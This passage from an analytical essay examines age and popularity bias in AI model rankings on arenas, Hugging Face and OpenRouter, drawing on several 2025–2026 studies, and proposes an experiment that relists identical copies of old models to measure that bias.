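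Under one proposed method, each developer ranks its own models, and the site caps each model's score at the lowest score among the models its developer ranked above it. Suppose two identical copies score 1,508 and 1,492 by luck. If the developer ranked the lucky copy first, the scores stand. If it ranked the unlucky one first, both copies get 1,492. The developer cannot know which copy will be lucky, so its best score averages 1,500, the same as with one copy. A developer that misjudges its models could distort the ranking, so one version of the method applies the cap only when the models' confidence intervals overlap.

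### Lists that rank models by popularity

The growth account better fits lists that rank models by downloads or likes, because the count is the score and users choose from the list. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied Hugging Face, a site where developers share models for download. Users can sort its models by downloads or likes, and those near the top are easier to find. The study left out models less than 180 days old because their counts might not have had time to stabilize.

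The period a count covers affects its age bias. Likes on Hugging Face accumulate indefinitely, while the download figure in this study covers only 30 days. An old model therefore keeps the likes it received years ago, but its download figure falls if people stop downloading it.

*Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* (Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen, 2026) reports that 0.0015% of models on Hugging Face receive 95% of downloads. To find out whether the popular models are the best ones, the researchers tested more than 2,000 models from four families. The models in each family descend from a common base model, so they take about the same computing power to run. All four families included rarely downloaded models that beat the popular ones. In the Llama 3.1 8B family, the best model at school mathematics scored 96.0%, compared with 83.2% for the best popular version.

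Some of the smaller differences, such as 67.1% against 66.0% on one reasoning test, could be luck from picking the best of hundreds of models. A gain of nearly 13 points is much harder to explain that way, so popularity is an unreliable guide to quality on this site.

However, the study does not show that early popularity caused the concentration. The most popular models are mainly official releases from well-known companies, and users may trust them for that reason. Over 90% of the better but obscure models also had no documentation of their particular strengths. Age is hard to separate from these factors because a modified model is always younger than its base model.

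*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence of age bias. Models from before 2023 have disproportionately many downloads because outdated software keeps fetching them automatically. One popular program, for example, downloads an old Meta model whenever it runs certain tests. This bias can arise even if nobody looks at a ranking. To reduce it, the researchers counted downloads only during a model's first year.

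Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, applied a growth model developed for scientific citations. They used it to predict how many modified versions of a base model other people would publish:

number of versions after t months = e^(λ × Φ((ln t − μ) / σ)) − 1

Here λ is the model's attractiveness, μ sets how soon people adopt it, and σ sets how long adoption lasts. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 toward 1 over time, so the final total depends only on λ. A base model with a λ of 5 ends up with about 147 versions and one with a λ of 6 with about 402, regardless of which was released first. At any given date, though, the older model may be ahead because it has had more time.

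The formula fitted most models reasonably well, but some fits gave implausible values, with λ as high as ten million. A good fit also does not prove that people copied earlier users, because other processes can produce a similar curve.

Lists based on current usage can favour new models instead. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracked sales on OpenRouter, where ten model versions took 88% of revenue in a typical week. But a typical version that was among the most capable at launch lost half its revenue share within 12 weeks of its launch period, and about 96% within a year. Newer versions from rival companies took four-fifths of the lost share.

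Developers stay in the top ranks longer than individual models do. According to *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), 35% of OpenRouter's top ten models by spending were still in the top ten after 12 weeks, compared with 80% of the top ten developers. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so older models may last longer among businesses that have built systems around them.

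Hugging Face has far more to gain from promotion than an arena does, but promoting models at random there would be a slow way to find good ones. Kahana and colleagues found that most uploaded models were poor or broken. Their method gives every model a few test questions, keeps the best 100, and spends the remaining questions on those. With an average of 50 questions per model, it found models with an average rank of 3.5 in one family, compared with 91 when the same number of questions was divided equally among all the models. A site could use this method to choose which obscure models to promote.

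### An experiment to detect age bias

An arena could measure age bias directly by listing an old model again as if it were new. The site would choose a frozen model that joined at least a year ago and still appears in battles, then add identical copies under new anonymous labels. Since the copies match the original in quality, a consistent difference in their scores would have to come from the listing date, the sampling or a fault in the setup. The identical copies that auditors used in 2025 ran at the same time, so they revealed chance differences but not an effect of age.

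Suppose the site does this for 20 models, with two copies of each. One copy, chosen at random, gets 1,000 battles a day for ten days, and the other gets 200 a day for 50 days, so each ends up with 10,000 votes. The site sets these rates in advance so that early results cannot affect them. If the site staggers the tests over the year, they take up about 5.5% of its annual capacity.

The experiment allows the following comparisons:

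| Comparison | Likely meaning of a consistent difference |
|---|---|
| Both copies against the original's published score | The listing date affects the score |
| Fast copy against slow copy after ten days | The number or rate of votes affects the score |
| Copies against the original's new votes from the same weeks | The copies or their opponents are not really equivalent |

If more votes raised a model's score, as the preferential-attachment account requires, the fast copies would score higher than the slow ones after ten days, when the fast copies have 10,000 votes and the slow ones have 2,000. If the copies' scores instead match each other and the score from the original's new votes, but differ from the original's published score, the likely cause is a change in voters or prompts since the original joined.

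If votes are independent and each original has 50,000 of them, the average difference between the copies' scores and the published scores would have a 95% interval of about ±1.3 points. The interval for the difference between fast and slow copies would be about ±3.7 points. Real votes are not independent, so standard errors should be clustered by voter and week to allow for correlation among votes that share a voter or a week.

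Clustering would widen the intervals. If it widened them in the same proportion as weekly shocks did in Chen and colleagues' study of voters' harshness, the ±1.3 points would become about ±3.3, which is still narrow enough to detect a ten-point age bias.

The site would have to run the copies with the same instructions and settings as the original. This would be easier with models that have downloadable weights, since the site could host every copy itself. The site should also keep the copies off the public list, so that developers do not benefit from a copy that scores well by luck. Battles between a copy and its original would be a further check, because each should win about half of them.
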